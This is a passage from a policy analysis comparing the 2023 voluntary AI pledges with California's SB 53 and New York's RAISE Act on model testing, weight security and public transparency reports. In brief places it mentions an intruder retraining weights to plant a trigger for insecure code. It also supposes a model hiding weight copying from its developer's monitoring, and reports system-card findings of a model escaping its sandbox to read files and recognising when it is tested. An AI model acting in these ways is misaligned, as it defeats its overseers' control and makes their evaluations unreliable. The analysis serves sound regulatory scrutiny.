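The earlier bills went further than either law, and most included an audit. An auditor examines records and interviews staff to find out whether the company followed its procedures, while an external red-teamer attacks the model to find out what it will do. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit by faithfully following poor procedures. Audits would therefore not have replaced the outside testing in pledge 1, but they would have let outsiders check whether the promised tests took place.

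The table follows the requirements for testing and outside checks through the drafts.

| Text | Testing | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 and then vetoed | Assess each covered model before use or release; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Yearly audit from 2026, with a redacted report made public |
| RAISE Act, earlier print | Describe the testing procedure in detail; keep repeatable records | Yearly audit from the start, with a redacted report made public |
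| Original RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Same as the earlier print | None |
| SB 53, with the July 2025 amendments | Describe testing procedures "in specific detail", and how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Yearly audit from 2030, with a summary to the attorney general |
| SB 53, as enacted | Describe how the developer "approaches" assessment | Describe the approach to using third parties |
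| RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" assessment | Describe in detail how it handles the use of third parties |

Of these texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has the clearest duty to test. Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. An auditor with access to unredacted materials would have reported any failures to comply. Each year, a senior officer would have signed a statement of compliance describing the tests and other evidence behind it.

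New York started out nearly as strict. New York State Senate print 6953-A required an annual independent audit and a safety protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Both requirements were gone by the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The passed version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still required a detailed testing procedure and repeatable test records. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 rewrite removed those provisions too, though its phrase "in detail" may be left over from them.

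California's committee apparently missed that New York had removed third-party audits from the RAISE Act. Its July analysis calls them "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53, and cites New York's example as a sign of their importance, but the footnote links to the earlier print of New York's bill. New York's legislature had already passed the bill without audits when California added them to SB 53 in July, partly to match New York.

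The committee also compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and it cited the California Report's view that outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are independent of the developer. Critics of mandatory audits had answered that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards for evaluating models, and practical obstacles to getting access to the models. As a compromise, the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the profession time to grow.

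Under the July amendments, the auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. Vague drafting would therefore have been a finding in itself, with a summary going to the attorney general. The bill lost the audit requirement in September, along with the demand for "specific detail" about testing procedures. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the law with SB 1047, also lists the removal of testing disclosures among the changes that narrowed the bill.

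Outside testers also lost a proposed whistleblower protection that summer. The July draft covered contractors who assess catastrophic risk, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September that the bill no longer did. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing such risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the attorney general, but it does not extend that protection to contractors doing the same work.

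Third-party safety audits have since returned in an Illinois bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, according to the trade news site CIO Dive.

### What developers have written

The laws leave so much to the framework that their effect depends on what developers choose to write in it. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says this plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities". The system covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't prescribe such a system, but it requires Anthropic to follow the one it published.

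Anthropic's separate voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covers outside review of its Risk Reports, which explain whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic writes, "we also aim to subject Risk Reports to review by credible, independent external parties". "Independent" is as strong as the language of pledge 1, but "aim to" is weaker, because a company that tries and fails to arrange a review has still kept its word. The promise is also to have a report reviewed, which may or may not involve testing the model.

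Anthropic has done more than this sentence commits it to. In 2026 it announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that it was in early discussions with several other organizations. Evaluators with this kind of access could learn much more than they would from a few days with a finished product. But neither state law requires such access, and Anthropic could withdraw it without breaking either law unless its framework promises it.

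OpenAI has also separated its legal document from its older safety policy. On 28 May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework covering SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new framework applies the relevant parts of that approach.

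This separation matters because the duty to comply covers only the frontier AI framework. Anthropic says its policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not designed to be comprehensive. If a company keeps its most demanding testing promises in a voluntary policy, an attorney general who wanted to enforce one would first have to show that it is part of the frontier AI framework. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection because it applies to any document. A company could violate the ban by claiming to use outside reviewers when it had none, but probably not by honestly stating an aim and later dropping it.

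Other developers had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Many elements were missing or underspecified, and the median score was 18 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent.

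The criteria were demanding because they adapt risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score does not mean that a framework would violate SB 53. It does suggest how little a company could specify before the law applied, and neither statute sets a minimum standard that would require companies to score higher.

### Fixed tests and small promises

The main argument for letting developers choose their own tests is that any list in a statute would soon be out of date. If a 2023 law had required every developer to ask its models a fixed set of questions about dangerous viruses, companies could have trained their models to refuse those particular questions. The test would also have missed newer risks, such as a model that runs for days with access to a company's computers. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulation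 must "keep pace with the technology itself". Singer and colleagues add that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state can let them design the practices and then verify their claims.

Americans for Responsible Innovation counters that a company can comply with SB 53 while promising very little, because nothing in the law prevents a developer from writing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The group adds that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires the company to justify any material change within 30 days of making it, but does not require the justification to be a good one.

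A company may break the law if it publishes only a statement that it does not manage, assess or mitigate catastrophic risks. Both statutes define a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an attorney general could argue that a statement without such protocols is not a framework at all. The Assembly committee seems to have read the bill more loosely, since it wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess the risks. The statutory definition should carry more weight than a committee's summary, but the standard it sets is low, and a modest annual test might meet it.

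A more realistic worry is that the duty to comply encourages cautious drafting. A company risked little legally by making an ambitious promise to the White House. Under SB 53, the attorney general could enforce a statement like "outside experts will test every model for four weeks" but could do almost nothing with "we seek outside input where appropriate." Companies have reasons to be specific, including pressure from customers, researchers and their own staff, but the law itself gives them an incentive to be vague. The audit question about unclear protocols would have addressed this directly. New York's "in detail" requirement is the closest surviving provision.

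The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to have no standard at all. SB 1047 required reasonable care without prescribing tests. One factor in judging that care was whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the standard would have risen as the field improved. It would also have left developers uncertain, because they might learn only in court that their tests had been inadequate, and the lack of agreed methods for evaluating models would make the court's job harder. But some developers now accept a firmer duty. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and engage external evaluators.

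### Verdict by element

Whether the laws are stricter than pledge 1 about running tests depends on how precisely a developer describes its testing. Publishing a precise testing program turns the voluntary promise into an enforceable duty, but a developer that publishes a vague framework may owe the state less testing than the signers promised in 2023. This element is harder to classify than the others, and "reinterpreted" is the fairest label for the change.

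| Element | Pledge 1 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Red-team all major releases in scope | Describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and follow the description | Reinterpreted |
| Outside testers | Use independent experts | Describe how the company uses third parties | Loosened |
| Acting on results | No promise | Describe safeguards, and apply those promised | Tightened |
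| Models in internal use | Not covered | Describe how the company assesses and manages the risk | Tightened |
| Societal risks | Give them significant attention | No duty | Loosened |
| Research on testing and safety | Advance it | No duty | Loosened |
| Keeping to the commitment | No legal penalty specified | A large frontier developer must comply with its framework or risk a penalty | Tightened |

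## Guarding model weights

Many safeguards that developers add after testing work only while the developer controls the model. A company that offers a model over the internet can filter its answers, watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these checks.

A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model that size takes expensive chips, but a thief without them can still sell or publish the weights. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

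An intruder could also change the weights, for example by retraining the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The developer might then release the altered model without noticing.

### Three measures and one clause

Pledge 3 is more specific than its title, which only commits companies to "invest" in security. In the White House text, the signers promised three measures for unreleased weights:

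- They will give access only to people whose jobs require it.
- They will set up a robust program to detect insider threats, consistent with how they protect their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets.
- They will store and work with the weights in an appropriately secure environment, to reduce the risk of an unsanctioned release.

The limit on access is the easiest part to check, because a company can list everyone who can reach the weights and ask why each person needs them. The insider program is harder to judge because the standard is how the company protects its other secrets, so a company that protects those badly could protect its weights just as badly and still meet the pledge. The pledge also doesn't define an "appropriately secure environment" or specify what kind of attacker the defences should be able to stop.

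Both laws replace these measures with one of the ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must address. The AGORA copy of SB 53 describes that subject as "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties, and the New York State Senate text uses the same words. As with testing, California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the subject, while New York requires a detailed account of how the developer "handles" it.

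Like the pledge, the clause focuses on unreleased weights and covers insider threats. "Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, even if the public can use the model, so the weights behind ChatGPT would count. If the word covered only models not yet on the market, a developer could leave its most widely used models out of this part of its framework. On either reading, companies can still publish their weights.

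Legislators added protection against modification, which the pledge does not mention, but left out all three of the pledge's measures. A developer can comply without a strict limit on access or an insider program, as long as its framework describes some other practices and the developer follows them. The clause also omits unauthorized access that involves no copying or change. If an employee only runs an unreleased model without permission, the incident may show that the developer failed to limit access under pledge 3, but the framework need not address it.

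As with red-teaming, "reinterpreted" is the best overall label, because the state can enforce the pledge's measures only against developers that write them into their frameworks. The clause also does not cover the weights of leading models below the computing threshold.

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have directly required developers to have reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before they began training a model. Those protections had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who establish themselves inside an organization's systems. A court could have decided that a developer's security was too weak, whereas SB 53's weight clause sets no minimum level of protection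 for a court to apply.

### What developers say they do

The best-known scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
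| SL2 | Professional hackers making a limited, opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Organized criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Google DeepMind used these levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

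Anthropic set its own standard, called ASL-3, and first applied it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It designed the standard to stop most attackers other than states. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize certain access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These limits slow theft because the files are large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to send out two terabytes, which gives the company time to notice.

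Shortly before the release, Anthropic clarified that the ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Pledge 3 has no exception for insiders. Anthropic could have kept the pledge through a separate insider program, but meeting the ASL-3 standard would not by itself have shown that it had.

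OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes controls such as giving staff only the access they need, monitoring systems for intrusions and commissioning independent security audits. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, would restrict a model in its most dangerous category to a small number of experts. Meta would also protect such a model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves it considerable room to decide how much security it can afford.

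The state can enforce the promises in these voluntary policies only if the policies are part of a developer's frontier AI framework. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its framework for SB 53 covers how it protects model weights. Under both laws, a framework must address how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, which makes it a natural place to name a security standard. Neither law requires a particular security standard or level.

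A named security level would be easier to enforce than a general promise of strong security, but compliance would still be hard to check. RAND's levels describe the attackers a company should be able to resist, and a company may not learn that it falls short of SL3 until a criminal group breaks in. A rule such as "two people must approve every copy" is easier to check because an investigator can look at the records.

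### Whether detail helps thieves

Business groups argued in 2025 that publishing such rules would be dangerous. The July version of SB 53 required developers to describe their weight security "in specific detail". In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared this to a bank posting online its camera positions, guard procedures and how often it empties the vault. The coalition also cited the California Report's advice that companies can safely publish general information about risks but should take care with specific vulnerabilities.

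The comparison is fair for some details. A thief would benefit from knowing which server holds the weights, how much outgoing data sets off an alarm, or which known flaw the company has not yet fixed. But a thief gains much less from learning that two people must approve every copy, that outside auditors test the defences each year, or that the company aims for SL3. Customers and regulators could use that information to compare developers. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows its general design, and RAND published its recommended defences openly.

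Legislators responded by removing "in specific detail" from the final bill. They kept a rule that lets developers redact whatever they must to protect their cybersecurity, provided that they describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows. The coalition still objected in September, arguing that requiring companies to justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose confidential information at all, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

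The redaction rule largely addresses the bank comparison, and it matters more in New York, where the law still requires detail. But the people who judge a developer's security may never see the most important parts. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but do not require them to send the state a copy. New York's DFS office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which could let its staff read the text redacted from the public versions.

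### When a developer must report a theft

Pledge 3 does not include a promise to report thefts to anyone. Both laws require reporting, but only for thefts that have already hurt someone. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (moving data out of a system) of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

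Earlier bills set a lower bar, as the table shows.

| Text | What could happen to the weights | When the developer had to report it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape | If it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
| Original RAISE Act, June 2025 | The same list | If it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
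| SB 53, July 2025 | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | In every case |
| SB 53, as enacted | The same as in July | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | The same as in SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury |

The condition entered SB 53 in the last weeks before it passed. The amendments that the Assembly committee set out on 16 July do not include it, but the text of 5 September does. *CA SB53* (2025), on the bill tracker LegiScan, lists amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The July amendments came a day after the committee's vote, so they probably made only the changes agreed there.

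The later September date is more likely. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the bill came back to her committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. That fits the changes the Assembly made on 5 September, at the bill's third reading. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, also attributes the condition to "the new amendments" but doesn't give a date.

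The committee's September analysis explains the change only briefly, listing the narrowing of some incidents to those that "actually result in harm" among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had complained about vague reporting triggers and about having to report incidents involving models that a developer no longer controlled, but it had not specifically asked legislators to exempt thefts that hurt nobody.

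There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, which might have required a developer to report "unauthorized access" to the weights when a contractor opened the wrong folder and closed it again. But requiring an injury excludes far more than trivial events. It also conflicts with the committee's statement that the reporting system should help the state identify potential harms before they become catastrophes. A stolen model may do its first damage months after the theft, when it is too late to recover the copy or warn likely targets.

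SB 1047's test would have excluded the contractor while covering the theft of a dangerous model. It would have required more judgment from developers, who would have had to decide whether a theft "demonstrably" increased the risk. But legislators accepted a similar judgment elsewhere in SB 53. A developer must report certain deceptive behavior by a model if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is hurt, and legislators could have applied that test to stolen weights.

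### A wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in its whistleblower chapter, part of California's Labor Code, also includes interference with weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition covers the weights of any foundation model, including one below the computing threshold.

This wider definition mainly affects which employees the chapter protects, since they must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards weights against thefts that might cause only financial damage can therefore qualify. The chapter protects a particular disclosure only if the engineer also reasonably believes that it reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. The wider definition does not expand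 what a developer must report to Cal OES.

The added words might cover almost any theft of valuable weights. Weights are usually trade secrets, a form of intangible property, and a secret can lose its value once a competitor has it. A lawyer could argue that the copying itself damages the developer's property. An opponent could reply that the developer still has its weights, and that "results in" requires further damage. SB 53's main chapter defines property to include intangible property, but the whistleblower chapter does not define it, so a court would have to decide. Both chapters exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares.

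Neither committee analysis explains the difference between the two definitions. In the July draft, the whistleblower chapter used the main chapter's definition of catastrophic risk and did not define a critical safety incident. The difference could be deliberate, to protect more employees, or an oversight in a bill that legislators rewrote quickly.

### A copied model and nobody hurt

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer that signed the pledges copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model onto a portable drive and then resigns. Ten days later, the company discovers from its logs that the weights were copied. It cannot locate the drive, and nobody has been hurt.

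The theft alone would not prove that the company broke pledge 3, since even good security can fail. If the engineer's job did not require access to the weights, the company broke its promise to limit access. If the job did require it, compliance depends on whether the company had a robust program for detecting insider threats and a secure place to work with the weights. Pledge 3 would not require the company to tell the government, its customers or other developers about the theft.

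Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the wording of the company's framework. If the framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights, and managers switched off that control to save time, the company has failed to comply and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework requires only "appropriate access controls", the attorney general would have a much weaker case. The company could also break the law by publicly claiming to have followed its framework when it knew it had not.

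The company would not have to report the theft to Cal OES as a weight incident. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not clearly apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, neither requirement would apply even if the company learned that the engineer planned to give the model to a group trying to make a biological weapon. The company could still call the police, and would have good reason to, but SB 53 would not require it to.

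The RAISE Act would lead to much the same result from 1 January 2027. A more detailed framework might give New York's attorney general a clearer promise to enforce, and a repeat violation could cost the company up to $3 million. The DFS office has the power to consider additional reporting requirements, and might try to use that power to cover thefts that hurt nobody. The company could object that the legislature had already chosen to require reports only when someone was killed or injured.

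Two of the other incident categories would not apply, because one covers harm from a catastrophic risk and the other covers loss of control that causes death or injury. The category for deceptive models might apply if the model had helped, for example by hiding the copying from the company's monitoring. The company would have to report the deception if it occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Both laws can therefore require a report when a model deceives its developer to help copy its weights, but not when a person steals them without the model's help.

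The theft could become reportable later. If someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient, the developer would have to report the theft once it discovered the connection. But it might never discover the connection, because it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's computers.

California might learn of the theft sooner from an employee. A security engineer who knew managers had switched off the two-person control could report the violation to the attorney general, and SB 53 would prohibit the company from retaliating. The rewritten RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, so a colleague in New York would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

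## Public reports on new models

The 2023 pledges and the two state laws all use the term "transparency report" for a document that a developer publishes with a new model. The pledged report is meant to help users understand what a model can do and where it falls short. The report the laws require is mostly a short list of product facts, to which large frontier developers must add a summary of catastrophic risks.

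### What each report contains

In pledge 6 of the White House text, the signers promised a report for every significant new public release within scope. It should include:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted;
- limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

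Under pledge 1, the report should also disclose the company's red-teaming and safety procedures.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patient notes. The hospital would learn from a good report under pledge 6 whether the model tends to invent details in long documents, whether its answers are biased against some groups of patients, and how it responded when testers tried to trick it.

The hospital would learn much less from the statutory report. According to the AGORA copy of SB 53, every frontier developer must publish its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with revenue below $500 million has to report only these items, none of which concerns safety testing.

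A large frontier developer must also summarize four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it conducted under its frontier AI framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model.

The New York State Senate text contains the same two lists. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

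| Element | The pledges | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, contact, release date, languages, output types | No promise | Required from every frontier developer | Tightened |
| Uses | Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Intended uses and general restrictions | Reinterpreted |
| Safety evaluations | Report those conducted | Large developers summarize catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Tightened for catastrophic risks, loosened for others |
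| Limitations in performance | Report significant ones | No duty | Loosened |
| Fairness, bias and other societal risks | Discuss them | No duty | Loosened |
| Adversarial testing | Report the results | Only if it forms part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Loosened |
| Part played by outside evaluators | No specific promise to report it | Large developers summarize it | Tightened |
| Timing | No deadline | Before or at deployment | Tightened |
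| Accuracy | No separate promise | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Tightened |

Restrictions and inappropriate uses differ in a way that the row on uses does not show. A restriction is a rule for customers, such as a ban on using the model to make weapons. An inappropriate use under pledge 6 can also be one that the model handles badly. If a model often misreads drug doses but its terms of service allow medical work, the pledge calls for a warning, while the statutes require only an accurate description of the terms.

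The summaries of catastrophic risk also depend on the framework, because the statutes require a developer to summarize only the assessments it conducts under that framework. A company whose framework calls for one biology test and one hacking test has two results to summarize. If its researchers run ten more tests for a scientific paper, the company can leave those out, as long as the omission does not make the report misleading.

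### When a report is due

Pledge 6 has no deadline. This became a problem in spring 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still had not published a card a week later, and people had been using the model for weeks by the time the company reported on its safety.

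Both statutes require a developer to publish the report before or when it deploys the model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers more releases than the pledge does. A developer that offers a powerful model only to fifty vetted security companies has arguably made no "public release" under pledge 6, but it has deployed the model under the statutes and must publish a report.

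Giving a model to a third party primarily for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send an unfinished model to outside testers without announcing it publicly. A company might try to use this exception to postpone the report by calling an early release a "research preview." That claim would be plausible for a release to two hundred invited testers, but hard to defend if a million people were using the model for their ordinary work.

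A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. Neither statute defines the phrase. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it largely sets its own standard for when a new report is due. One company might publish a new report whenever additional training moves a model past a risk threshold, while another might judge case by case. Smaller frontier developers need not publish a framework or any other rule for deciding.

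Companies often change a model without changing its name. If a developer retrains a model to refuse fewer chemistry questions, the model may become more dangerous even though it knows no more chemistry than before. Whether the developer must then publish a new report depends on how its framework treats changes in behavior. Even so, the law goes further than pledge 6, which covers only new models.

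Developers can comply by including the required information in a larger document, such as a model card or system card, instead of writing a separate one for the state. A system card usually covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* notes that developers already disclosing this information in their cards would meet the requirement. The rule saves duplicate work, but it doesn't require companies to mark where the required information appears, so readers may have to search a document of several hundred pages for eleven items.

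Davis Wright Tremaine also contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, which requires companies to make similar disclosures directly to regulators. A public report lets customers, researchers and journalists check a company's claims. It also gives the company more reason to leave out details that could help a rival or an attacker.

### What a developer may leave out

Pledge 6 allowed companies to withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would not be "responsible". This exception is reasonable, because a report that explained exactly which laboratory problems a model solved for its testers could help someone make a weapon. But the pledge doesn't require a company to mention that it has withheld anything, so readers can't tell whether the company withheld a result or never ran the test.

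The statutes replace this exception with a redaction rule. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs about virus experiments to protect public safety. Readers would know that the experiments happened, and the attorney general could ask for the missing text in a dispute.

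The rule sets stricter procedures for withholding information than the pledge does, but it accepts more reasons. The pledge allows secrecy where disclosure would be irresponsible. The statutes also protect trade secrets, even when disclosure would harm only the company's commercial interests. A developer could try to redact an evaluation method, for example, because the method was expensive to develop.

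A company may seldom need to redact its transparency report, because the statutes require only summaries. If it runs forty biology tests, it can write that the model stayed below the company's threshold and omit the individual scores. Omitting them is not a redaction, so the company doesn't have to explain it. The main legal limit on such a summary is the ban on misleading statements.

### False and misleading statements

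No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Both bans cover statements made anywhere, including in published reports, blog posts, and interviews with executives.

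A statement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether its model could help make a biological weapon, and the model reaches the danger level in two. Its report gives only the three reassuring results and concludes that "testing found no cause for concern". Leaving out the other two would probably make the report materially misleading, because they would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk.

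The bans do not apply to a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If a company tests a model carefully, reports that the model cannot carry out a certain attack, and learns six months later that a new technique makes the attack possible, the exception should protect the original claim. An executive who sincerely describes a model as safe without reading the test results may have acted in good faith, but the statement was probably not reasonable.

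The exception matters because model evaluation is still uncertain. Without the exception, a developer might avoid firm conclusions for fear that later evidence would prove them wrong. Even with it, a company's lawyers may prefer short reports, since the attorney general could challenge each additional claim about catastrophic risk.

The bans leave out most of what pledge 6 covers. A developer that exaggerates its model's accuracy in medicine or denies a known racial bias violates them only if the claim also concerns catastrophic risk. Consumer protection law may still apply. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under either statute.

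Neither statute expressly requires a developer to correct a report after publishing it, but some developers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a dated log of changes that lets readers see what the company claimed at launch and what it changed later. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving people. It added that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected several health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the tests.

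### Checking a system card against both lists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is an example of a large developer's report to compare with the two lists. The two products share weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. The card names SB 53 among the laws that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework addresses. According to the card, the framework applies to models covered by such laws, but that passage does not specify whether this model is one of them.

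| Item | Source of the request | What the card provides |
|---|---|---|
| Website and contact | Law | Anthropic's web address and a link to its support page |
| Release date | Law | The date on the cover |
| Languages | Law | A statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language |
| Output types | Law | Text only |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Law, and in part pledge 6 | General use for Fable, vetted access for Mythos, and a link to the usage policy |
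| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Law, and in part pledge 6 | Findings on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and alignment |
| Outside evaluators | Law | A general account, with individual contributions in later sections |
| Other steps under the framework | Law | Use of outside evaluators' findings in launch decisions |
| Limitations in performance | Pledge 6 | Findings on factual errors and honesty, among others |
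| Bias | Pledge 6 | Tests of political even-handedness and social bias |
| Adversarial testing | Pledge 6 | Results of attempts to get around safeguards or plant hidden instructions |
| The model's own welfare | Neither | An assessment of about 27 pages |

The card covers nearly all the items the statute requires, though some in little detail. SB 53 requires "the languages supported by the frontier model", and the card's introduction does not list any. A later section reports on multilingual tests, but a customer who needs Tamil or Swahili would want a direct statement of whether the model supports it. The date on the cover is the release date only if Anthropic launched the model that day.

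The risk findings are more informative because they show where the risk has grown, which a statement that the model met the company's standards would not. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rates the risk from automated AI research as low. For alignment, the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

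No state law requires developers to report a model's limitations, which a company would want to know before using the model for customer service or research. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. If an operator instructs it to assert something false, it complies more often when it judges the harm to be low. On factual questions without access to sources, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

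The card is more than 210 pages long, but its four-page executive summary and three-page introduction contain most of what the statutes require. The rest is mostly methods, detailed results, and subjects the statutes don't list. The welfare assessment, for instance, includes interviews with the model about its circumstances. Anthropic also reports that an external tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity and included it "for transparency".

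The statutory phrase about the "extent" of outside involvement allows very different answers. Anthropic says that it ran most evaluations itself and that findings from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, were consistent with its own judgment on automated AI research. OpenAI gives more detail about one of its evaluators, Apollo Research, which had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. Apollo found little misbehavior but concluded that this was weak evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often recognized that it was being tested. A reader who didn't know the length of the test or Apollo's caveat could easily have taken the result as an endorsement.

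### Whether a thin minimum helps

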